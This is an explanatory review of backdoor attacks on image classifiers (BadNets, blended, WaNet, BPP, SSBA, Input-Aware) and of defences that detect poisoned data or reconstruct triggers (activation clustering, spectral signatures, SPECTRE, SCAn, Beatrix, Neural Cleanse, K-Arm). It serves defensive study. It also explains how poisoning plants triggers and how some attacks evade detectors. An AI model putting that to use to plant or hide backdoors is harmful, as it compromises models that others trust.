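# Locating backdoor triggers in image models: from pixel searches to interventions on internal activations

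## What a backdoor in an image model is and what finding it involves

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. Most research on backdoors in vision concerns image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list. A backdoored classifier still labels ordinary images correctly, but when an image carries the attacker's trigger, it returns the label the attacker chose, called the target class. The trigger may be a sticker, a faint pattern or a slight distortion of the whole picture.

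Attackers can insert a backdoor because few organisations build an image model entirely by themselves. They gather training images from the web, pay others to do the training, or download a finished network and adapt it. The organisation then measures accuracy on test images and finds nothing wrong, because none of the images carries the trigger. Finding the backdoor means looking for the model's response to an input that the organisation does not have. Some methods search over pixels and observe the model's output. Others read or alter the network's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes before producing an output. A practical question is whether methods that use activations find triggers that pixel searches miss.

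### How poisoned training images plant a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to sort US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, using a mix of altered and unaltered photographs. In the altered ones, they had pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each stop sign and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit".

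The training procedure is ordinary. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an image into a label, until its outputs match the labels in the training set. In an altered photograph, the octagon, red paint and lettering all indicate a stop sign, and only the sticker goes with the label "speed limit". The easiest way to fit both the altered and unaltered photographs is to let the sticker override the other features.

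Gu and colleagues trained three such networks, with a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as the sticker. The networks misclassified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean photographs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. The bomb network did worse on clean speed-limit signs, getting 76.3% right against 88.3% for the backdoor-free network, so a buyer who checked accuracy class by class might have become suspicious. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is weak evidence, but it does show that a physical object can work as a trigger.

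An attacker may need to poison very few images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added poisoned photographs to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000. With a pair of purple sunglasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned photographs were enough to make the network identify more than 90% of faces as the target person when the sunglasses were pasted on. The attack required no knowledge of the network's design or the rest of the training data.

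In both experiments the attacker changed labels as well as images, which researchers call a dirty-label attack. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned image keeps a plausible label, and attacks that edit a trained model's weights without changing the training data.

### Poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate

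Three numbers describe an attack: the poisoning rate, the clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR). CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker stamps a white square on 500 of the training images and relabels them "airplane". The poisoning rate is 500 / 50,000, or 1%. If the trained network labels 9,350 of the 10,000 clean test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 93.5%. The attacker then stamps the square on the 9,000 test images that do not show airplanes, and the network labels 8,730 of them "airplane". The ASR is 8,730 / 9,000, or 97%.

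Clean accuracy would not distinguish this network from one trained without a backdoor. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defences, reports 93.65% for a backdoor-free network of a common type on the same data.

Leaving the airplanes out of the attack success rate (ASR) matters because even a network with no backdoor would otherwise score about 10% here, just by labeling real airplanes correctly. The formula that Abbasi and colleagues give includes them, since it averages over the whole test set.

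Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained 11,120 backdoored networks with varying triggers and poisoning rates, and found that the size of the trigger influenced the attack more than the poisoning rate did. A bigger patch makes the attack more effective but is easier to spot.

### What a trigger can be

A patch trigger has a simple formula:

$$x' = (1 - m) * x + m * d$$

Here *x* is the original image, *x'* is the triggered image, and *d* is the pattern. The mask *m* is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much the pattern replaces the image at each pixel, and the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. For a BadNets sticker, *m* is 1 inside the sticker and 0 everywhere else.

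*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced TrojanNN, an attack that also uses a patch, but one whose colours the attacker computes. Starting from a trained network, the attacker fixes the patch's outline (an apple-shaped logo in one example) and picks a neuron, one of the units inside the network, that the pixels under the patch can easily influence. The attacker then adjusts those pixels until the neuron responds strongly; in the paper's illustration, its value rises from 0.1 to 10. Retraining the later layers ties that neuron to the target class. The attacker doesn't need the original training images, because the network itself can be used to generate artificial substitutes.

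If *m* has the same small value α at every pixel, the formula gives the blended trigger of Chen and colleagues, in which a pattern, such as a picture of Hello Kitty or random noise, lies faintly over the whole image. With α = 0.1, an image pixel of brightness 200 under a pattern pixel of brightness 50 becomes 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185. The attacker can poison the training set with a faint pattern to get past anyone who inspects the data, then attack with a stronger one, which succeeds more often.

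The other attacks can't be described by a single *m* and *d* fixed for all images. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) warp the image instead of adding anything to it. They draw random shifts for a coarse grid of points, four by four in their experiments, smooth these into a shift for every pixel, and apply the same slight warp to every poisoned image. Networks trained with ordinary poisoning responded to pixel-level side effects of the warp, so Nguyen and Tran also trained on images with a disturbed warp and the correct label. After this, only the chosen warp triggered the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 the network reached 94.15% clean accuracy and an ASR of 99.55%.

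The BPP attack, from *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022), uses a reduced number of colours as its trigger. An ordinary image stores each colour channel of a pixel in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. BPP rounds these to 5 bits, or 32 levels, so a value of 100 becomes about 99. Dithering, which spreads each rounding error over neighbouring pixels, hides the bands of flat colour that rounding would leave. When people were asked to tell triggered images from clean ones, they misjudged 49.4% of the BPP set, about what guessing would give, compared with 30.9% for WaNet and 5.0% for a patch. The network still responded to the trigger, with an ASR of 99.91% on CIFAR-10.

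In two further attacks, the pattern differs from image to image. SSBA, introduced by Li, Li and colleagues (2020) in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, uses a separate network to hide a short string of text in each image as faint noise that varies with the image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a generator to make a new pattern for each image, and train the classifier to ignore patterns made for other images. On CIFAR-10, the matching pattern triggered the backdoor 99.32% of the time, while the classifier still correctly labelled 88.16% of images carrying another image's pattern. Li and colleagues argued that the main defences at the time all relied on poisoned images sharing one trigger, and both attacks break that assumption.

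| Attack | Part of the image it changes | One pattern for all images? | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | Yes | Training data |
| TrojanNN | Small patch | Yes | A finished model, which the attacker retrains |
| Blended | Whole image | Yes | Training data |
| WaNet | Whole image | No, but one fixed warp | Data and training |
| BPP | Whole image | No, but one fixed rounding rule | Data and training |
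| SSBA | Whole image | No | Training data |
| Input-Aware | Small region | No | Data and training |

### Four questions that run together

People use "detecting a backdoor" to mean finding out whether a model has a backdoor, which class it targets, what the trigger looks like, or where the trigger acts, in the image or in the network. Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open. Wu and colleagues separate some of them in their benchmark, which distinguishes deciding whether a model has a backdoor, locating the trigger in a poisoned image, and identifying the neurons involved.

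A detector can return a probability that a model is backdoored without identifying the target or the trigger. A heat map can mark the region of an image that most affects the model's answer, but a clean model also relies on some regions more than others, so the map alone does not establish a backdoor. A search over pixels can find a patch that pushes many images into one class, but it may not be a patch that anyone planted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI research programme, describes how easily this happens, since clean networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, small changes computed to cause an error, whose effects on the model's outputs look much like those of triggers.

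Some backdoors can't be described by one image location, one patch and one target class. A warp changes the whole image, so it has no specific location there, though it may still have a definite location inside the network. A picture of a patch can't represent it either, because the trigger is a rule for moving pixels. A backdoor can also have several targets. In one variant, Gu and colleagues trained a digit classifier to read every triggered digit as the next one up, which gave the network ten targets.

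### What the defender has to work with

A defender's access to the training data affects which of these questions they may be able to answer. Someone with the whole training set is well placed because it contains the poisoned images, including their triggers, and the task is to separate those images from the rest. Buyers seldom have the training set. Reese and colleagues point out that many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data.

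Such a buyer typically has the weights and perhaps a few clean images. Wu and colleagues allow several defences a clean sample amounting to 5% of the training data. The buyer has no example of the trigger and has to work out from the network what it might be. Someone who runs a model already in use may instead have one suspect image. The trigger, if there is one, is in that image, but the defender has no second triggered image to compare it with. A defender who can only query somebody else's model can change the image and watch the label, but has no access to the activations.

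Researchers who study how backdoors work often use the trigger itself, which no defender has. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) compare clean and triggered copies of the same images, and state that they do not intend this part of their method as a defence. Such a result may show that the trigger has left a clear mark inside the network, but it does not show whether someone who doesn't know the trigger could find that mark.

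### Two kinds of network

A convolutional network passes the image through a series of layers. In each convolutional layer, small filters slide across the previous layer's output and respond to local features, such as edges and patches of colour in early layers and larger shapes in later ones. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given image. Activations in these layers keep the image's spatial layout, so a sticker in the bottom corner of the image first affects activations in the same corner of the early layers. The last layers combine the activations into one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

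A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, 16 pixels on a side in the widely used ViT-B/16 model, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a patch token. It adds one extra token, [CLS], which collects information about the whole image. The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, twelve in ViT-B/16. In each block, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a small network processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the numbers already in the tokens, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model computes its label from the final [CLS] token, so a sticker in one patch can change the label only if information about it reaches [CLS].

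The same triggers work on both designs. Karayalçin and colleagues report a mean attack success rate of 97.7% across 33 backdoored vision transformers. That average excludes networks on which the attack succeeded less than 90% of the time. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack success rate was only about 40 to 70% on some of the networks they tested.

### Correlation and causal tests

Gu and colleagues compared the average activations in the last convolutional layer of one of their traffic-sign networks on clean images and on images with a sticker. Three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present. This is a correlation. The neurons might cause the wrong label, or they might only respond to the sticker, a small yellow square, while another part of the network causes the error.

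A causal test changes a component of the model and checks how the output changes. One version silences the suspected neurons while the model classifies a stop sign with the trigger sticker on it. If the label goes back to "stop", the backdoor depends on those neurons. Another version uses a clean stop sign and sets the neurons to the values they have when the sticker is present. If the label flips, those neurons are enough to set off the backdoor without the trigger.

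Gu and colleagues ran an experiment that was partly an internal intervention. They multiplied the weights that feed those neurons, to make them respond more strongly, and then retrained the network's last layers to recognise Swedish signs, as a buyer adapting a downloaded model might. The attack aimed to produce any wrong label. The Swedish network got 61.6% of stickered signs right without amplification, 45.1% with the weights multiplied by 20, and 30.8% with them multiplied by 100. This change in accuracy is better evidence than the correlation, but it is still hard to interpret. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%, so the amplification affected more than the backdoor. Each amplified network also had newly retrained last layers, so the amplification was not the only change. A strict internal intervention leaves every weight as it is and alters activations during a single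 forward pass, the network's computation on one image.

Causal tests can be done on the pixels, without access to the inside of the network. Covering a sticker and seeing the label return to "stop" is one such test. Finding neurons that respond to the sticker does require that access, but it shows only a correlation until someone changes those neurons' activations and checks whether the label changes.

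## Finding poisoned training images by their activations

A person has little hope of finding poisoned images by eye when the training set holds tens of thousands of images and the trigger is one grey pixel. Several methods use a network's activations instead. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records its activations for every training image, and checks each class for a group of images whose activations differ from the rest.

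Such a group is likely because a poisoned traffic-sign network gives a real speed-limit sign and a stickered stop sign the same label for different reasons. The activations that lead to that label therefore probably differ.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) built a procedure on this idea in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The defender runs each training image through the trained network, records the activations of the last hidden layer (the one just before the output) as a list of numbers, and then analyzes the activations of each class separately.

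The next step shortens each list to ten numbers, because distances between points become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. The researchers used independent component analysis, which looks for a few statistically independent signals that account for most of the data. Six or fourteen numbers worked about as well as ten. The 2-means algorithm then splits the class into two clusters. It picks two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

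Since 2-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. The simplest check is to compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while a class with 15% poison split 85 to 15. But the most uneven clean classes split 70 to 30, and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 71 to 29, so size alone would not have distinguished them.

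The silhouette score measures how much closer each point is to its own cluster than to the other one. A score near 1 means the two clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means the split is arbitrary. No clean class scored above 0.11, and most poisoned classes scored 0.15 or more. The warning-sign class scored 0.09 with and without poison.

The most reliable check also required the most computation. The defender removes a suspect cluster, trains a new network on the remaining images, and uses it to classify the removed ones. If they are stop signs with stickers, the new network mostly labels them as stop signs, because it never learned to associate the sticker with speed limits. The researchers divided the number of removed images that the new network assigned to their given label by the number it assigned to the most common other label. A ratio below 1 indicates poison. Across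 ten classes, nine of images and one of film reviews, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner, and each poisoned digit was labeled as the next digit up. With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of images correctly into clean and poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so the network's processing had separated the two groups. On US traffic signs with a Post-it trigger, the method sorted every image correctly. It also worked on mixed classes. When the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, accuracy was 99.9%.

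These were fairly easy tests, with simple images and a lot of poison. On the traffic signs, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor with 10% poison or less, so that experiment did not test attacks that succeed with a few percent.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave every image an outlier score instead of dividing each class in two. Take one class, and let $h_i$ be the activations of image *i* in a late layer, written as a vector. The defender computes the average $\bar{h}$ over the class, subtracts it from every $h_i$, and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The top right singular vector of this matrix, *v*, is the direction along which the class's activations vary most. Each image's score is its squared projection onto that direction:

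$$\tau_i = \left((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

An image with a high score lies far from the class average along *v*, in either direction. The defender chooses an upper limit on the number of poisoned images in a class and removes the highest-scoring images, one and a half times as many as the limit. The defender doesn't know the target class, so they do this for every class and then retrain the network from scratch. With a limit of 250, each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes loses 375 images. If only one class contains poison, at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are clean.

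Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class that already had 5,000 clean ones. The triggers were a single pixel, a small X or a small L. In one test, the poisoned images were airplanes labelled "bird". With 250 of them, the attack success rate was 74.2%. The removal step missed 57 poisoned images, but these were too few to keep the backdoor working. After retraining, the attack success rate was 2.0%. A network trained on clean data classified 1.2% of the same triggered airplanes as birds. With 500 poisoned airplanes, the removal step missed only seven. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%.

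The researchers also merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class to see whether a more varied class would hide the poison. The method still removed every poisoned car image from the merged class. The same calculation failed to pick out the poison when applied directly to the pixels.

### How much poison it takes to stand out

The test works only if *v* points roughly from the clean images towards the poisoned ones, and this depends on how much variance the poison adds. Suppose that a share *e* of the class is poisoned, and that the average activation of the poisoned images lies a distance *D* from that of the clean ones. The average of the whole class then lies *eD* from the clean average and (1 − *e*)*D* from the poisoned average. Weighting the squared distances by the size of each group gives the added variance along the shift:

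$$(1-e)(eD)^2 + e\left((1-e)D\right)^2 = e(1-e)D^2$$

The same term appears in the proof by Tran and colleagues.

Now let *e* = 0.05, and let the natural variance be 1 along the shift and 4 along some other direction, perhaps one that separates flying birds from perched ones. With a shift of 10, the poison adds 0.0475 × 100 = 4.75 to the variance along the shift. The total is 5.75, which is more than 4, so *v* points along the shift. Poisoned images score about 91 on average and clean images about 1.25, so the defender can easily remove the poisoned ones.

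With a shift of 5, the poison adds only about 1.19 to the variance along the shift, for a total of 2.19. The other direction now has the larger variance, so *v* points along it. If the poisoned images are spread along that direction in the same way as the clean ones, their scores look ordinary, and the defender removes images of birds in unusual poses instead. The spectral test misses the poison because it measures along the wrong direction. Along the shift, the two averages are five standard deviations apart, and if both groups followed a bell curve, a cut halfway between them would misplace fewer than 1% of the images.

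In this example, the shift has to be almost 8 for the test to work. If the shift stays at 10, the poisoned share has to be slightly over 3%, so an attacker who succeeds with fewer images is harder to catch. Tran and colleagues proved that their method separates the groups when *D*² is at least 6σ²/*e*, where σ² is an upper limit on the natural variance in any direction. That would require a shift of about 22 here, so the test can succeed at much smaller shifts than the proof requires. Researchers who already have the trigger, such as Karayalçin and colleagues, can measure the shift directly, but a defender has to infer it from the mixture.

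### Allowing for natural variation

Poison of this kind was often missed in real networks. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) poisoned CIFAR-10 with trucks labelled "deer", using a single coloured pixel as the trigger. With 500 poisoned images, the spectral test reduced the attack success rate from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate fell only from 89.0% to 88.0%. With 125, it rose from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the test had removed clean deer images and left the poison in place.

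Clustering did poorly even with 500 poisoned images. The attack still succeeded 82.0% of the time, although Hayase and colleagues gave clustering outside help in choosing the right cluster. They removed only a random selection of images from that cluster, which may have made clustering look somewhat worse than it is. Still, the result is much worse than the near-perfect ones on digits and traffic signs.

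SPECTRE whitens the activations before looking for outliers, rescaling them so that clean images have the same variance in every direction. In the example with a shift of 5, whitening reduces the variance of 4 to 1. The variance along the shift is still 2.19, which is now the largest, so the poisoned images stand out.

Whitening requires the variance of the clean images, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimators, which are designed to keep a small minority of bad points from moving the estimate far. It first reduces the number of dimensions, since 5,000 images per class are too few to estimate how 4,096 activations vary together. Its final score combines an image's distance from the average in all directions with its distance along the top direction, because poison sometimes spreads over several directions.

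SPECTRE found 249 of 250 poisoned truck images. It found 203 when the researchers whitened the data with an ordinary variance estimate, which the poison distorts, and 131 when they left out whitening. In all nine of their pixel-trigger tests, the attack success rate after retraining was 0.2% or lower. The defender has to supply an estimate of how much poison there is.

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces SCAn, which estimates natural variation from all the classes together. It treats each image's activations as the sum of an identity, shared by the whole class, and a variation due to things like lighting and pose. SCAn relies on this variation having the same distribution in every class, which is plausible for traffic signs or faces, though perhaps less so for a collection that mixes frogs and trucks. The defender estimates the distribution from a small set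 of clean images. SCAn then measures how much better two identities fit each class's activations than one does, keeping the variation the same. If the improvement is much larger than is typical across the classes, SCAn reports the class as infected.

Tang and colleagues compared SCAn with activation clustering on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They set each detector to catch 95% of infected classes. With ordinary triggers, neither method raised a false alarm. With triggers that work only on images from particular classes, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of the clean classes and SCAn flagged 0.15%. On CIFAR-10, which mixes animals and vehicles, the rates were 21.1% for activation clustering and 0% for SCAn.

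SCAn still depends on the clean and poisoned averages being different. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* that this difference becomes much less useful when the trigger changes from image to image, as in the Input-Aware attack. Their method, Beatrix, measures which features occur together. A convolutional layer has many channels, each holding one filter's responses across the image. For each pair of channels, Beatrix multiplies the responses at matching positions and adds up the products. These sums form a table called a Gram matrix. Beatrix also computes tables from higher powers of the responses, which give more weight to strong responses.

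Beatrix uses about 30 clean images per class to estimate a normal range for every entry in these tables, and it scores a new image by how far its entries fall outside those ranges. It could catch a trigger that barely changes the average activations, if two filters that rarely respond together on clean images do so when the trigger is present.

Ma and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well each method identified infected classes. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the infected classes and if most of the classes it flags are infected.

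| Method | GTSRB, same trigger on every image | GTSRB, trigger varies by image | CIFAR-10, same trigger on every image | CIFAR-10, trigger varies by image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 92.5% | 11.1% | 79.1% | 42.1% |
| SCAn | 96.2% | 36.9% | 91.4% | 47.1% |
| Beatrix | 96.8% | 91.1% | 92.7% | 90.9% |

The 11.1% score is low mostly because of false alarms. Activation clustering flagged 74.4% of the infected classes, but only 6.0% of the classes it flagged were infected.

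### The shared assumption and recent results

All these methods assume that clean and poisoned images separate somewhere in activation space, though they look for different kinds of separation. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls this assumption latent separability. Attackers have designed poison to break it. Against one such attack, from *Checkerboard* (2026), spectral signatures caught none of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 15% of the clean ones.

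Separation can also fail when the attacker isn't trying to avoid these tests. Nguyen and Tran applied the spectral test to 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped images from their WaNet attack and found no separation along the top direction. They suggest this is because older attacks work through a few dominant backdoor neurons, which WaNet doesn't produce.

Clustering also has trouble with natural triggers, which are patterns that flip the output of a network that nobody attacked. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), silhouette scores did not distinguish sets containing images with these triggers from clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher. Perhaps natural triggers act through features that the network already uses for ordinary images, in which case there would be no reason to expect a separate cluster.

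In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues call activation tests powerful when their assumptions hold and the defender can see inside the model. *SCR* (2026) introduces a screening method that uses clean reference data and compares it with older detectors. On each of three datasets, every older detector, including a variant of Beatrix, failed against at least one attack. SCR detected at least 98% of poisoned images in every setting, with an average false-positive rate below 2%, and it removed no images from clean training sets.

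SCR's 98% is impressive, but SPECTRE, SCAn and Beatrix also did very well in the papers that introduced them. Tests on later attacks, or on a wider range of attacks, then revealed cases that some of these detectors missed. SCR probably misses some attacks too.

Larger systems still use the two original tests as components, but combine them in opposite ways. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), on medical imaging, includes an indicator that flags an image only if both tests do. The image must be in the top tenth of its class by spectral score and belong to the smaller of the class's two clusters, which must make up no more than 35% of the class. Without this size limit, the clustering test would flag the smaller cluster in every clean class. Requiring both tests to agree reduces false alarms, but the indicator misses any poisoned image that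 either test misses.

*SCRUB-FL* (2026) flags an image if either test flags it. The paper deals with federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The flagged images are only a starting point for further cleaning, so extra false alarms may matter less than missed poisoned images.

### From suspect images to a trigger

These tests give the defender a list of suspect images, or sometimes just a suspect class. They don't identify which part of each image is the trigger, though a person may be able to work that out. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues arranged the images from a suspect cluster in a mosaic, which plainly showed stop signs with Post-it notes in a class of speed-limit signs. A mosaic of slightly warped images would probably reveal that the labels were wrong, since the cluster would be full of objects from other classes, but the warp would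 be very hard to see. If the attacker had left plausible labels in place, there would be no wrong labels to notice either.

The evidence from the activations is also only a correlation, so a cluster or a high score does not establish what produces the target label. Retraining without the flagged images tests the causal role of the training data. If the backdoor disappears, those images were needed to create it. Only an internal intervention could test whether the direction *v* carries the trigger's effect. Tran and colleagues could measure the attack success rate after retraining because they had made the trigger themselves, but a defender who hasn't identified the trigger can't.

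Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all need the poisoned training set, which the buyer of a finished model usually lacks. SCAn and Beatrix can also check images as they arrive at a running model, using a small clean sample for comparison. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 triggered images to become reliable, so an attacker might succeed dozens of times before then. Beatrix can check each image separately, but it too can't detect the attack until the attacker uses the trigger.

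## Reconstructing the trigger by searching over pixels

A buyer who has only a trained network and some clean images can look for a backdoor before any attack. The usual approach is trigger inversion, which searches for a pattern that makes the network assign many kinds of clean images to the same class when it is added to them. If a white square makes a network classify every traffic sign as a speed limit sign, the search should find a pattern close to that square.

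### How Neural Cleanse works

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) finds the smallest pattern that moves images into each class, then checks whether one class needs an unusually small pattern, which would suggest a backdoor. If a backdoor's trigger covers 16 pixels, then changing 16 pixels is enough to move almost any image into the target class. Moving every image into some other class usually takes a much bigger change, because the new pattern has to outweigh everything else in the picture.

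Neural Cleanse uses the patch formula from the first section, with a mask *m* and a pattern *d*. To test class *t*, it looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(t,\ f((1-m)*x + m*d)\big) + \lambda \sum_{i} m_i$$

Here *X* is the set of clean images and *f* gives the network's probability for each class. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of class *t*. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so the first sum shrinks as more of the altered images move into class *t*. The second sum adds up the mask over all pixels, so a solid 4 × 4 patch has a mask size of 16. λ sets the weight given to mask size, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the pattern kept moving more than 99% of the clean images into class *t*.

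The defender searches by gradient descent, as in training a network, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the mask and pattern instead. At each step, the defender calculates how a slight change to each mask value and each colour would affect the total, then moves them all a little in the direction that lowers it. The mask can take values between 0 and 1 because slight changes would be impossible if a pixel could only be in the patch or out of it.

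Researchers still use the method as a standard test. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents a new attack, uses a version that takes 300 steps per class. This version also adds a small penalty for differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours solid patches over scattered dots.

### When a mask is abnormally small

Suppose the defender runs the search on a ten-class network and gets masks of size 92, 101, 88, 97, 105, 94, 99, 90, 103 and 31. The median is 95.5. The distances from the median are 3.5, 5.5, 7.5, 1.5, 9.5, 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 64.5, and the median of these distances, the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 5.5. The anomaly index of a class is

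$$\frac{|\text{size} - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

For the last class this is 64.5 / (1.4826 × 5.5), or about 7.9. The factor 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Here it flags only the last class, because no other class has an index above 1.2.

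Medians work better than averages for this purpose because one extreme value barely moves them. The ten sizes average 90, and their standard deviation is about 20, mostly because of the last mask. The last class is therefore only 2.9 standard deviations below average.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. Four had a BadNets-style white square covering about 1% of the image, and the other two were face-recognition networks with TrojanNN triggers covering 7%. The smallest mask scored above 3 in every backdoored network and below 2 in every matching clean one.

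The method was less precise at identifying the target. In a network that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged the true target and 23 others, so a defender would have been right to reject the network but would have had 24 candidates for the target. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 of 1,283 clean classes would fall below the threshold by chance, although the clean version of this network had none.

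### Large and distributed triggers

Neural Cleanse's search should never need a pattern bigger than the planted trigger, so the trigger's size is an upper limit on the size of the target's mask. When the trigger is large, this limit is too loose to help. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on German traffic signs from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels, and the target's mask was no longer unusually small once the square exceeded 14 × 14, about 19% of the image. On the face dataset, which has 1,283 classes, they could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, since a pattern must be larger to move images from more classes into one.

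A distributed trigger can be almost invisible and still have a large mask. A blended trigger with α = 0.1 changes each pixel only slightly, but on a 32 × 32 image its mask totals 0.1 × 1,024, or about 102. That is more than six times the size of a solid 4 × 4 patch, and in the ten-class example it would be among the mask sizes of the clean classes. The search might find a smaller pattern that activates the same backdoor, but there is no particular reason to expect this. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a CIFAR-10 network with a hard-to-see trigger had a highest anomaly index of 0.81, compared with 1.32 for the clean network.

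The search can't reconstruct a trigger that warps the image, because no single mask and pattern describes a warp. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues criticise earlier inversion methods for assuming a fixed pattern. Their own method constrains the network's activations as well as the pixels.

The anomaly index also misses backdoors when there are many target classes, even if every trigger is a small patch. On the traffic signs, detection became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers, because small masks were no longer rare. The search still reconstructed every trigger correctly, and all the target classes had smaller masks than the clean ones. A person inspecting the reconstructed patterns could have noticed the backdoors that the index missed.

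If several triggers lead to the same target, one search tends to find only one of them. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target. They had to find a trigger and retrain the network against it three times before every square's attack success rate fell below 5%.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) report in *TABOR* that Neural Cleanse failed almost completely when they varied the trigger's size, shape and position. They argue that such changes can leave the search with many more patterns that work but are unrelated to the backdoor. TABOR therefore adds penalties to the loss, including penalties for scattered masks and for masks that cover the main object. It also scores the finished patterns on more than their size. The penalties rely on the trigger being a compact shape near a corner, the only kind Guo and colleagues consider, so they would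 not help with a blend or a warp.

### Source-specific backdoors and many classes

Some backdoors work only on images from one class. Suppose a sticker makes a model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs but has no effect on other signs. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that sends images of every class to the target class, so the search has to return a pattern larger than the sticker.

The defender can instead run a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. Wang and colleagues found a source-specific backdoor in a digit classifier this way. But *N* classes make *N*(*N* − 1) pairs, which is 90 for ten digits, 1,806 for 43 traffic signs, and about 1.6 million for the face network with 1,283 people. The ordinary scan of the face network took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. At the same speed, scanning every pair would take about nine months.

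The ordinary scan can be too slow for a large network, so Wang and colleagues also tried a shortcut. They ran about ten steps for every class, kept the 100 classes with the smallest masks, and finished the search only for those and a random sample of the others. This cut the scan from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still found the target class.

The shortcut fails if the target's mask shrinks slowly at first. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports this in networks from TrojAI, which repeatedly tested detectors on new sets of clean and backdoored networks. In one network, the target's mask was larger than many others until the fifth round of the search, so discarding the larger masks early would have eliminated the target.

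### Choosing which class to search next

K-Arm, proposed by Shen and colleagues, never discards a class for starting slowly. It treats choosing which search to run next as a multi-armed bandit problem, like a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play. Each "arm" is a search for a pattern that moves either every class or a single source class to a given target. With *N* classes, there are *N* searches of the first kind and *N*(*N* − 1) of the second, or *N*² in total.

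The scanner runs every search for two short rounds, then runs one search at a time. In 70% of rounds it picks the search with the best score, which depends on how small the mask is and how quickly it has been shrinking. In the other 30% it picks at random, so a search that started badly gets more chances. A clean class may produce a fairly small mask early on, but the search then tends to stall, and the scanner moves on to other classes. Shen and colleagues found that, across 400 backdoored networks, the true target had the smallest mask in only 60 to 70% of them after the opening rounds, but in about 90% by the end.

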